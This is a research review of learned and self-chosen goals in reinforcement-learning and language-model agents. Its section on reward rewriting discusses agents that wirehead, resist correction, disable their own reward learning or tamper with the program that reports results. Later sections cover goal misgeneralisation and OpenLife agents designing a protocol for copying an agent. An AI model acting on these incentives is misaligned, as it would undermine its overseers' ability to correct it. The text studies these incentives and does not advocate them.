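Trying thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only when each has a few adjustable numbers. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced the search with gradient learning. Their reward function is a neural network with a memory, so it can take into account everything that has happened to the agent in its lifetime. Each lifetime has many episodes and starts with a random policy. The policy learns from the network's rewards, and the outer process trains the network to increase the extrinsic reward that the agent collects over its lifetime. The outer gradient is

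$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G^{\text{life}}_t\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; \nabla_\eta \theta\,\right]$$

The last factor measures how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy's parameters through learning. The middle factor measures how those parameters affect the probability of the action the agent took. $G^{\text{life}}_t$ is the extrinsic reward from step $t$ until the end of the lifetime. The outer process therefore changes the rewards in ways that would have made actions followed by high extrinsic reward more likely. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, so the researchers trace the effect through only a limited number and train another network to estimate the later returns.

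In one test, a room contained three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed from one lifetime to the next. B was never worth having, C was never bad, and A could be very good or very bad. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the learned reward encouraged the agent to try A in the first episode, C in the second and A again from the third. It discouraged B throughout. The same reward network produced these shifts by responding to a longer history each time, though an observer might conclude that the agent had changed its mind twice.

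In another test, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes, and the network learned to anticipate the swaps. A few episodes before each swap, it began to give negative rewards for the object that was still more valuable. This made the policy less fixed, and the agent adapted faster after the swap. In a third test, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open any box. An agent trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open one, while an agent trained on the learned reward explored near-optimally.

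These agents had an advantage over the ones trained on ordinary rewards, because the reward network had already learned from many earlier lifetimes. A fairer comparison is with RL², which also learns over many lifetimes but passes on a policy instead of a reward. RL² did better when the agent's controls stayed the same, since a new agent with a learned reward has to start from random behaviour. The learned reward was more useful when the agent changed. It could still train agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, agents with extra diagonal moves, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. RL² did poorly with reversed controls. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward function captures what an agent should achieve, while a policy captures how to do it with a particular set of actions.

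The designers still controlled the outer level by specifying the extrinsic reward, and the network learned whatever helped agents collect it.

### Expected prediction error

Gershman (2025) argues in *Subjective functions* that reward functions learned in this way are not truly subjective, because an outside measure of performance anchors them. Researchers use such an anchor because a system that could choose any reward function might choose one that gives the maximum reward for everything.

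Gershman proposes an outer objective that depends on the agent itself, which he calls a *subjective function*. The agent chooses a goal $g$ and earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. The subjective function scores each possible goal using the agent's internal state, so two agents with the same skills in the same place can prefer different goals. In his view, a good subjective function should lead the agent to many different goals, move it on quickly from those it has achieved, and reuse calculations the agent already makes. It should also be hard to satisfy by self-deception and should not depend on whether the designer treats something like hunger as part of the agent or part of its environment.

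Maximising expected reward at the outer level would fail the first of these tests, because the agent would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach. Gershman's alternative is based on the *prediction error*, the difference between what the agent receives and what it expected:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

$R_g$ is the reward for the goal, and $\hat V_g(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the value of state $s$ when it is pursuing that goal. The outer level adds up the errors that the agent can expect:

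$$U_g(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t\Big] = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

In the sum, every estimate after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the true value $V_g$ and the first estimate remain. This cancellation requires the estimates to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent calculates the errors. A goal scores well if the agent can do better than it expects on that goal.

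| Goal | True value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neighbouring cell | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hold the key | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Go through the locked door without the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the far corner, a skill it has partly lost | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

The robot would choose the key. Once its estimate for the key rose to 0.60, the error would be 0 and the robot would move on. A second robot with the same abilities but an accurate estimate would have no reason to choose the key. Pepper's preferences also depend on the agent's own history, but its counting rule favours what is familiar, while this rule favours results better than the agent expected.

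The last row shows a difference from learning progress, which drew CURIOUS back to skills it was losing. Gershman's rule keeps the sign of the error and steers the agent away from outcomes that are worse than expected, at least until its estimate has fallen. He sees this as an advantage because an agent attracted to both positive and negative errors could spend a lot of time in bad states. However, the rule could also let old skills decay.

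### What "Subjective functions" leaves untested

Gershman reports no experiments and says the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm. One difficulty is that the agent doesn't know $V_g$. If it did, it would use the true value as its estimate, and every expected error would be 0. Because it doesn't, it needs a separate way to predict where its estimates are too low. Gershman describes a related algorithm that learns to predict such errors for individual actions, but nobody has shown that this would work for choosing among a vast number of goals.

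The protection against self-deception is also uncertain. An agent could arrange constant pleasant surprises by never raising its expectations. Gershman replies that slow learning would lower the value that the agent achieves, and he suggests an objective that includes value directly:

$$\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)\,U_g = V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, an agent scores 0.12 if it achieves a value of 0.6 and expects 0.6. An agent that learns badly scores 0.3 if it achieves only 0.3 and expects 0. The accurate agent scores higher only if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. This example shows how much the result depends on $\alpha$, but it doesn't prove that the method would fail, because the accurate agent can also go on to other goals. Gershman leaves the choice of $\alpha$ to future experiments.

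Gershman supports the idea with findings from psychology. In a gambling task, for instance, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. Other findings are weaker evidence, because the theory can explain either seeking information or avoiding it unless researchers measure expectations separately. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing, which fits the theory if their expectations are too optimistic. Pigeons will accept half as much food in return for a light that signals early whether food is coming, which fits if their expectations are too pessimistic. Gershman calls for experiments on whether the theory can predict which goals people choose.

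### Keeping a reward or rewriting it

So far, the inner learner has had no control over changes to its reward. An agent that could foresee or cause such a change might have a reason to prevent it or bring it about, depending on which reward function it uses to judge the future.

Suppose the robot in the grid has 120 moves left, needs twelve moves for each trip through the door, and returns to the start after each one. It discovers that it can rewrite its reward function to give 1 for every move, whatever it does. After rewriting it, the robot would have no reason to go anywhere, so suppose it stays where it is.

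| Choice | What the robot then does | Total by its present reward | Total by its future reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reward for the door | Goes through ten times | 10 | 10 |
| Rewrite the reward | Stays where it is | 0 | 120 |

If the robot judges both futures by its present reward, it keeps that reward. If it judges each future by the reward it will have then, it rewrites. The two calculations differ only in a subscript:

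$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_{t}(h_k)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

In the first, $r_t$ is the reward function the agent has when it chooses. In the second, $r_{k+1}$ is whatever reward function it has after step $k$.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analysed two kinds of agent mathematically. A *hedonistic* agent judges outcomes by its future reward function, and they proved that its best strategy is to give itself the maximum reward for everything. A *realistic* agent judges outcomes by its present reward function and correctly predicts how a change to itself would affect its behaviour. They proved that if it starts with an optimal policy, any change it makes to itself will leave its actions just as good by its original reward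 function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion, but for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases value. The 2016 proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

A third kind of agent, which Everitt and colleagues call *ignorant*, evaluates outcomes with its current reward function but doesn't predict that rewriting this function would change its behaviour. In the example, it would expect ten trips through the door either way, so it would be indifferent to rewriting the function and might do so by accident.

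The realistic agent is safer in one respect, but it has a reason to resist correction if its designers made a mistake in the original reward. It also has a reason to switch off any learning meant to improve its reward function, so a realistic inner learner could oppose the outer process that trains it. The proof also doesn't rule out another kind of cheating. A realistic chess agent wouldn't rewrite its reward for winning, but it might tamper with the program that reports who has won.

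These results describe ideal agents that know exactly what each change would do. The inner learner in Zheng and colleagues' system is much simpler. It has no action that rewrites the reward network, and it learns from the return within a single episode, so it has little opportunity to act on either incentive.

### Which reward should judge a changing agent

The same choice arises when an AI system changes a person's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied this problem, for example in recommender systems. Their work is about human preferences, and only its formalism carries over to an agent that changes its own reward. They extend the Markov decision process so that an action can affect the reward function as well as the state:

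$$P(s_{t+1}, \eta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \eta_t, a_t)$$

In their work, $\eta$ describes the person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs. For an artificial agent, it can stand for the parameters of its reward function. The formula describes how the reward function changes but doesn't specify which version should be used to score the agent's steps. *Real-time reward* scores each step with the reward function at that step, and *initial reward* scores every step with the first one.

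In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first step at −100 and each later step at +100, so the total real-time reward from influencing him is zero after two steps and positive from the third. The influence is never worthwhile under initial reward. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, initial reward favours keeping him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

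The time horizon affects the robot in the same way. Suppose the robot needed 100 moves to rewrite its reward and earned nothing during them. With the door, it earns one point every twelve moves, and after the rewrite it would earn one point per move. Measured by real-time reward, its total would be higher with the rewrite from the 110th move on. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile. A short horizon removes some incentives to change the reward function but not all, since some changes increase reward immediately.

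"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight ways to decide which of a person's reward functions should count. Each one either could encourage an AI to influence the person in undesirable ways or was so cautious that it might prevent the AI from doing anything. For people, the choice is partly moral, because it isn't clear whether a person's earlier or later self should have authority. The designer of an artificial agent can decide which of the agent's reward functions counts, but still has to deal with the incentives that choice creates.

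An agent that judges by its present reward function won't always choose to keep that function. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his present preferences, he should become a poet, even though this will change those preferences.

The forager illustrates a different reason for an agent to change its reward function, which is that it performs poorly by its present one. Everitt's theorem assumes an agent that already acts optimally by its present reward, so no rewrite could improve its behaviour by that standard. The forager rewarded only for eating was far from optimal. Even judged by eating alone, it would do better with a reward that mostly favours exploration, because it would eat about 409 worms instead of one. But its faulty model gave it no way to foresee this,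 and the researchers found the better reward through their own search.

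## What language-model agents do when given no task

In the systems described so far, an observer could usually trace a change in the agent's pursuits to a reward, a counting rule or a list of weights. A language-model agent, a large language model run in a loop with tools and memory, ordinarily has none of these while it runs. It receives no reward for its actions, and the model's own weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed. Some of these agents still take up projects and return to them for weeks, and most of what they carry from one day to the next is text.

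### How notes carry an interest forward

Most of the experiments use some version of the same loop:

1. A program wakes the model and shows it a set of standing instructions and the notes it has written so far.
2. The model chooses something to do and does it with whatever tools it has.
3. It writes new notes.
4. The program clears some or all of the remaining text and wakes the model again.

Let $p$ be the instructions, $m_t$ the notes at the start of cycle $t$, and $o_t$ everything the agent observes during the cycle. Its actions $a_t$ and its next notes come from

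$$(a_t,\, m_{t+1}) \sim M_\theta(p,\, m_t,\, o_t)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The weights have no time subscript because nothing retrains the model. If the instructions stay the same too, the agent can behave differently in its hundredth cycle than in its first only because of its notes, its surroundings or chance.

One of the island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied drew a new figure each hour. It chose a sailboat as "a nautical companion to the anchor" from an earlier session. It was the only copy of the model with a note about an anchor, though every copy has learned that anchors go with boats.

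The other twelve agents all noted that they could climb by jumping and moving at once. This one never made that note, and it never got onto a raised platform in its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. It is unclear whether it drew because it couldn't climb or was too busy drawing to learn how.

The deletion tests described earlier give stronger evidence. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another agent needed 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the island's highest point. In a different test, it got more objects there than before, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand. Editing a text file can therefore change which method an agent chooses. But these deletions all concerned techniques, and the researchers didn't delete an agent's list of drawings to see whether it would stop drawing.

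### A small model with poor notes

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, ran the loop with Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. At the start of each run, the agent wrote itself a task, then tried to solve it by writing and running code. It could list, read and write files, and it used one file as long-term memory. The rest of its working text disappeared when the run ended. Unlike the trained task proposers described earlier, this model had probably never been trained to choose tasks.

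One language-model agent given no task wrote a calculator, a password generator, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter, and programs that check for leap years, palindromes, and prime, square, and perfect numbers. These are common programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the agent's choice to the model's training data.

Some of the repetition came from incomplete notes. The agent sometimes finished a task without recording it, or recorded the result without the task. If a note reads only "17: True", for example, the agent can't tell on its next run that it has already written a prime-number checker. Since it is the same model with the same habits, it is likely to write another. The tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged the agent to save the task, its actions and the outcome together.

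User feedback was lost in a similar way. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choice in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect was short-lived. In the formula, the request was part of $o_t$ but was not included in $m_{t+1}$.

The agent also explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and even then it often got stuck rereading the same ones. Nachkov and colleagues describe all this without counts and for only one model. A larger model may well keep better notes.

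### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran agents built on six leading commercial models of the time, with three runs of ten cycles for each model. The agents could save memories in a database and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent wrote first. They couldn't run code or act on anything else. They kept their full history of messages and thoughts from cycle to cycle, so they were less likely than Nachkov's agent to lose a project by forgetting to save it.

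The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. But it also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that rested for ten cycles would have ignored part of its prompt, so the study can't show whether these models would explore without being told to.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In the first, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it like an engineer. One agent based on OpenAI's o3 started with ant colonies, proposed a "negative pheromone" that would warn ants away from bad routes, and turned this idea into an algorithm. It wrote a test program that it couldn't run, and found four bugs by tracing through the code step by step.

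In the second pattern, agents ran experiments on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes first. It called the result an "exciting discovery" and changed the experiment so that it predicted only the general type of action. In the third pattern, agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. One Opus agent, for example, compared its identity to a jazz improvisation.

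| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between models are probably real. If each run had drawn its pattern at random in the table's overall proportions, there would be only about a 3% chance of three or more of the six models showing the same pattern in all their runs. Szeider goes further and describes some models as deterministic, but three runs can't establish that. A model that chose projects 80% of the time would still choose them in all three runs about half the time. He also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, at or close to zero, so runs of the same model were less independent than they look. Grok still showed all three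 patterns at a temperature of zero.

The operator may have influenced the results as well. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini, which usually examined their own nature, sent the operator an average of 8.3, 7.7 and 5.3 messages per run, while the other three models sent between 0.7 and 2.3. Agents that examine their own nature may simply ask more questions, but the replies also gave them more to write about on that subject and sometimes changed their direction. When an Opus agent asked what would count as winning the "game" between them, the operator replied that it wasn't an infinite game, since he was mortal. The agent then wrote about how limited time creates meaning.

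Another part of the study shows that notes alone don't determine what an agent does. After the tenth cycle, Szeider gave each agent's history to all six models as if it were their own, and asked each model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Given the same histories from Sonnet, Sonnet rated itself 8.3 on average and GPT-5 rated itself 3.7.

These ratings are also poor evidence about the agents' inner states. In the lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) describes a follow-up in which four models tried to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each attempt, they rated how unpleasant the task was on a seven-point scale. One group had a tool that only reported that the agent's state had returned to normal. Using it lowered the rating by an average of 1.17 points, while a tool with a neutral message had little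 effect. An agent's note that a project is exciting may be just as sensitive to the surrounding text.

### Newer models

In that lecture, given in March 2026, Szeider still based his account of free-running agents on the same 18 runs. The island study comes closest to repeating his experiment with 2026 models. Its GPT-5.5 agents often tidied their files, much like a GPT-5 agent in Szeider's study that built a system for managing its own knowledge. The Claude agents differed more between the two studies. All three Opus 4.1 agents in Szeider's study turned to philosophy, whereas the Opus 4.7 agents in the island study mostly built, climbed and made up games.

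The newer model may have different inclinations, but its environment was also very different. Szeider's agents had no objects or working programs, so their own situation was one of the few things they could investigate. Even on the island, some agents sometimes did nothing. One built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, wrote that it was resting on the edge, and then answered each automatic reminder to continue with a single full stop.

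Informal tests suggest that much of the variety in what agents do depends on keeping notes. Changkun's March 2026 essay, *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes giving coding agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude always made Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always made a to-do app. Each attempt began in a fresh environment, so the agent had no record of earlier attempts. The island agents also started out identical, but they kept their notes and ended up with quite different histories.

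Agents with long memories don't necessarily choose useful work when given the freedom to choose. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes a week in October when each agent in a long-running group of language-model agents could choose its own goal. They made generative art, news digests and bots that used NASA material, but they kept struggling with supposed software bugs that were mostly their own mistakes with the interface. When they could choose again in December, according to AI Digest (2025), they began by writing elaborate bug reports, until one of the project's creators reminded them that most of the bugs were user error. They then built more useful things, including a protocol for managing memory. In both weeks, a person had told the agents to choose a goal, so neither week tested whether they would have chosen one without being told to.

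### OpenLife: six agents on a budget

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran their agents for much longer and connected them to the real internet. Six agents ran for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, "me" used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4, a smaller local model. They could use online services, post publicly, and talk to one another and to people on Discord, a chat platform.

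Each agent had files describing who it was and how it should act. The program showed these files to the model whenever the agent started running, and the agent could rewrite them. A background process looked for patterns in the agent's memories and suggested changes. Other processes stored statements from its experience in a network and linked those that a language model judged related in meaning. After ten weeks, sami's network had 2,690 connected items, with clusters on subjects such as failed attempts to make money. Old concerns could therefore return through the network as well as the agent's description of itself.

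Money took the place of food for these agents, since every call to the model cost some and an agent that ran out would stop permanently. In the need-based agents described earlier, a formula turned each shortage into a reward. Here the agent only received information about its budget, and its response was left to the model. Early on, a program woke sami every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep, so the researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then chose its name and rewrote its self-description around a message: "To the next self who wakes up: good morning. Start reading here."

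The agents saved their money, waited, and changed how they tried to earn more. When mass posting got little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce and to building relationships. None earned enough to survive on the initial $600 balance, so from 9 May the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. After 85 days, a stranger bought sami's book of essays for $5. Because the agents received the allowance whatever they did, the later part of the study provides little evidence of how they would behave if their survival depended on their work.

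They also did things with no obvious connection to survival. By the end, uro had composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and liv was animating artificial-life models with text characters. Nobody had assigned these projects, but they did have outside influences. The researchers had told the agents that they were artificial life, which may explain liv's subject. The title of sami's book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, uses the researchers' term for what they hoped to create. Sami also made a small game, largely because a stranger had asked for one in a forum comment.

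### Unprompted activity and its causes

Masumori and colleagues counted a Discord message as spontaneous if nobody had messaged the agent in the previous 15 minutes. At first almost every message was a reaction. Later, most were spontaneous. They also measured how distinct the agents became in their solo work, meaning output that no incoming message had triggered. The changes happened alongside changes to the system:

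| Period in 2026 | What the researchers changed | Spontaneous share of messages | Distinctness of solo work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Agents still joining | Low | Near zero |
| From late April | New instructions and a single continuous record for each agent | Rising steeply | Rising |
| From 9 May | Daily allowance | High, with fewer messages in total | Peak in mid-May, then steady at a lower level |

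The instructions are the most serious confound. The software's default prompt described the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals, instructed it not to seek self-preservation or power, and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read. The steep rise in spontaneous activity came after these changes. The researchers think the changes plausibly caused much of the rise, but say they can't separate the two.

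The 15-minute rule adds a smaller problem, because it counts a larger share of an agent's messages as spontaneous when the agent receives fewer messages. If an agent writes at random times and never responds to anyone, and messages to it arrive at random at an average of 12 an hour, about 5% of its own messages will count as spontaneous. At an average of 2 an hour, 61% will, even though the agent behaves the same way. This effect may have helped to keep the share of spontaneous messages high after 9 May, when the agents became quieter. It is a less likely explanation for the rise in late April, when they were becoming more active.

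People opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested, and they added new processes, sensors and tools during the run. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to the code under human supervision. The researchers considered these interventions part of the method because they wanted to study how the agents would shape their surroundings, but an agent's new interest could have followed from a new tool. The researchers also did not hide the study from the agents. Some agents discussed the research and proposed changes to it, so their writing about selfhood and survival may partly reflect what they had learned about the project.

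### Measuring how far the agents drifted apart

To measure distinctness, Masumori and colleagues turned each piece of writing into a point in a space where texts with similar content lie close together. They then calculated a silhouette score. For one text, this is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the same agent's other texts and $b$ is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. If $a$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.2. A score near 0 means that the agents' texts are thoroughly mixed, and a score near 1 means that each agent has its own tight cluster.

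In solo work, the average score rose from about zero and stayed well above zero through June, while in Discord conversation it stayed near zero. The researchers controlled for how much each agent wrote, so the later drop in volume doesn't explain the result. They caution that the score reflects what the agents wrote about and did, which isn't the same as a stable personality. An agent that writes about music all day will be easy to distinguish from one that writes essays, even if both would make the same choices in a new situation.

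The agents also ran on four different models. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the agents already running in early April had a score near zero. But the new instructions may have allowed existing differences in how the models behaved to show more. Comparing sami with uro, or liv with ne, would control for this because each pair shared a model.

### Preset exploration and goal-free societies

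Unsupervised work doesn't have to involve this much freedom. GenericAgent, a system from 2026 that automates work on a computer, can explore while its user is away. By default, a timer sends it the same prompt every six minutes, telling it to consult its exploration procedure. The procedure scores each possible task $t$ from 1 to 10 on four criteria and combines them:

$$S(t) = 0.3\,B + 0.2\,D + 0.3\,U + 0.2\,I$$

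Breadth, $B$, is high for categories in which the agent has few skills, and depth, $D$, is high for skills that it already uses often. A language model estimates the task's usefulness, $U$, and its originality, $I$. For example, a task with $B=7$, $D=1$, $U=7$ and $I=5$ gets an overall score of 5.4, so the agent would rank it above a task with $B=1$, $D=9$, $U=7$ and $I=5$, which gets 5.2. The list of tasks must also cover at least four categories.

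Experience can change the weights. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the system cuts the weight of the criterion that contributed most by 10%. If a task scored below 5 but the skill proved popular, it raises that weight by 10%. It then rescales all four weights to add up to 1. For example, a cut to the weight for breadth would lower it from 0.30 to about 0.28 after rescaling. GenericAgent's developers don't yet have enough long-term data to show that these adjustments help. They also chose the criteria and the rule for changing the weights, which adjusts them according to how useful the skills are to the user. OpenLife's agents had no such formula, and sami could rewrite the description of itself that guided its next choice.

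*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025), a proposal for a workshop on open-ended learning, describes societies of agents that would get even less direction. They would have no extrinsic rewards and would learn alongside people in a shared environment, driven only by curiosity. Wu-wei is a Taoist term for action without forcing, and the paper compares the people's role to tending a garden. "Goal-free" here means that nobody gives the agents a goal, though they could still set their own. Someone would also have to supply the curiosity, through an intrinsic reward or, as in Szeider's and Nachkov's studies, through the prompt.

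The agents in OpenLife formed something like a small society of this kind, though they also had to worry about money. They warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace. They also designed a system for vouching that another agent was genuine and a protocol for moving an encrypted copy of an agent if the others agreed that its computer had failed. The researchers saw no attempts to escape their control, but they monitored the agents and could stop any of them. Conversation sometimes revived an inactive agent and sometimes trapped the group in self-reinforcing loops. The agents also took on different social roles. The others addressed sami most often, liv addressed the others most often, and nyx stayed at the edge of the group. Because nyx was the only agent with a small local model, its position may have had more to do with its abilities than with any preference for solitude.

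## Whether a new goal is a new preference

It seems natural to say that uro, the OpenLife agent that composed music unprompted, came to like making music. An observer could say that CURIOUS, the simulated robot arm, lost interest in pushing cubes and took up stacking them. A sceptic would answer that neither agent has changed what it ultimately wants.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

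1. A rule produces every new goal that the agent adopts.
2. The rule serves a fixed quantity, such as learning progress.
3. Therefore only the agent's means have changed.

CURIOUS fits both premises because it chooses its goals throughout training with one fixed formula, based on learning progress. When the arm stops improving at pushing, it switches to stacking for much the same reason that the robot in the grid stops fetching the key once someone has unlocked the door.

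The sceptic's account fits Pepper less neatly, because each visit changes the ranking that its planner uses. The sceptic can say that Pepper always wants whatever is familiar, and that different places are familiar at different times. But a description that loose would rule out almost any change of taste. Even someone who gives up football for opera would count as having the same preference, because they have always wanted "whatever they enjoy most".

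A language-model agent fits the first premise in a sense, because its fixed weights turn its notes and observations into its next action. But nobody has identified a fixed quantity that uro's choice of music serves.

The argument also has a gap, because it draws a conclusion about what the agent wants from premises about its goal-setting rule. To connect them, the sceptic has to assume that an agent pursues whatever its goal-setting rule serves.

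### What shaped an agent and what it pursues

That assumption is doubtful even for CURIOUS. Learning progress determines which goal the arm gets, but the policy that stacks cubes earns its reward only for reaching the goal.

Evolution favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but people tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce experiments on whether trained agents pursue their reward.

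The best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than its training reward.

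Success rates alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The sceptic can use these results in reply. The CoinRun agent had stopped learning before the researchers moved the coin, whereas CURIOUS applies its formula every time it picks a goal, so learning progress keeps influencing what it does. The reply is weaker for a language-model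 agent, whose training is over. None of the agents in the coin experiments chose its own goals.

The coin experiment is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it to explain how AI systems can acquire unintended goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that if the training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

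### Preferences left over from earlier training

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, and another 96 had a second stage, usually with a different object as the goal. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, over 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs.

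Training had never required the agents to choose between objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability that an agent would choose A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs with 89.73% accuracy. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that their reward did not specify.

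After the second stage, the agent still placed some value on features of the first goal, such as its shape, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less, so reversing the two stages could produce quite different preferences.

Two agents can therefore have the same current reward but rank objects differently. Explaining where a preference came from doesn't make it a preference for reward, so the sceptic can't rely on the whole history of rewards instead, even though Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

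The persistence is less impressive than it sounds, because each second-stage maze in these runs contained only the new goal object, so an agent lost nothing by still valuing features of the old one. The experiments also don't give a simple rule for which features an agent will value. Shape generally mattered more than colour here, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

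### The same argument applied to people

People also acquire goals through processes they didn't choose. Suppose neuroscientists found that a single learning rule in the brain produced all of a person's new interests and always served the same quantity. The sceptical argument would then imply that a man who converted to a religion and gave away his possessions had changed only his means of serving that quantity.

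A sceptic could accept this and say that people only ever want one thing, such as pleasure. On that view, nobody's preferences ever change, and we would need a new term for the difference between a convert and someone who no longer wants food because he has just eaten.

A better reply is that anyone can read such a quantity in the code of CURIOUS, but nobody has found one in people. The argument then depends on facts about each system. The reply still doesn't show that an agent wants what its rule serves.

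Psychology gives some reason not to put too much weight on where a goal came from. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), a paper about goals that language models write for people, discusses self-determination theory, which holds that people can internalise a goal from outside and make it their own. By analogy, a goal that came from a fixed rule could still become an agent's own.

The case for calling a new goal a new preference would be stronger if an agent kept pursuing the goal after it stopped serving the original purpose. CURIOUS shows little sign of this. It mostly drops a goal once its success rate on that goal stops changing, as a sceptic would expect if the goal were only a means.

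### When a means becomes an end

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a person's motive that began as a means can continue after its original purpose has gone. He called this *functional autonomy*. One of his examples was a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living, and who may still long for the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. If an artificial agent developed such a motive, a former means would have become a final preference, and the sceptic's conclusion would be false for that agent.

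Langosco and colleagues found something similar in a maze with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. The test reversed this ratio, but the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward.

The agent may have collected keys out of a habit that used to work, rather than because it had come to want them for their own sake. It wasn't learning during the test, so it couldn't adjust to the new numbers. Allport's banker, by contrast, has had years to notice that he no longer needs a sailor's wages. An agent would resemble him more closely if it kept collecting surplus keys after long experience of finding them useless.

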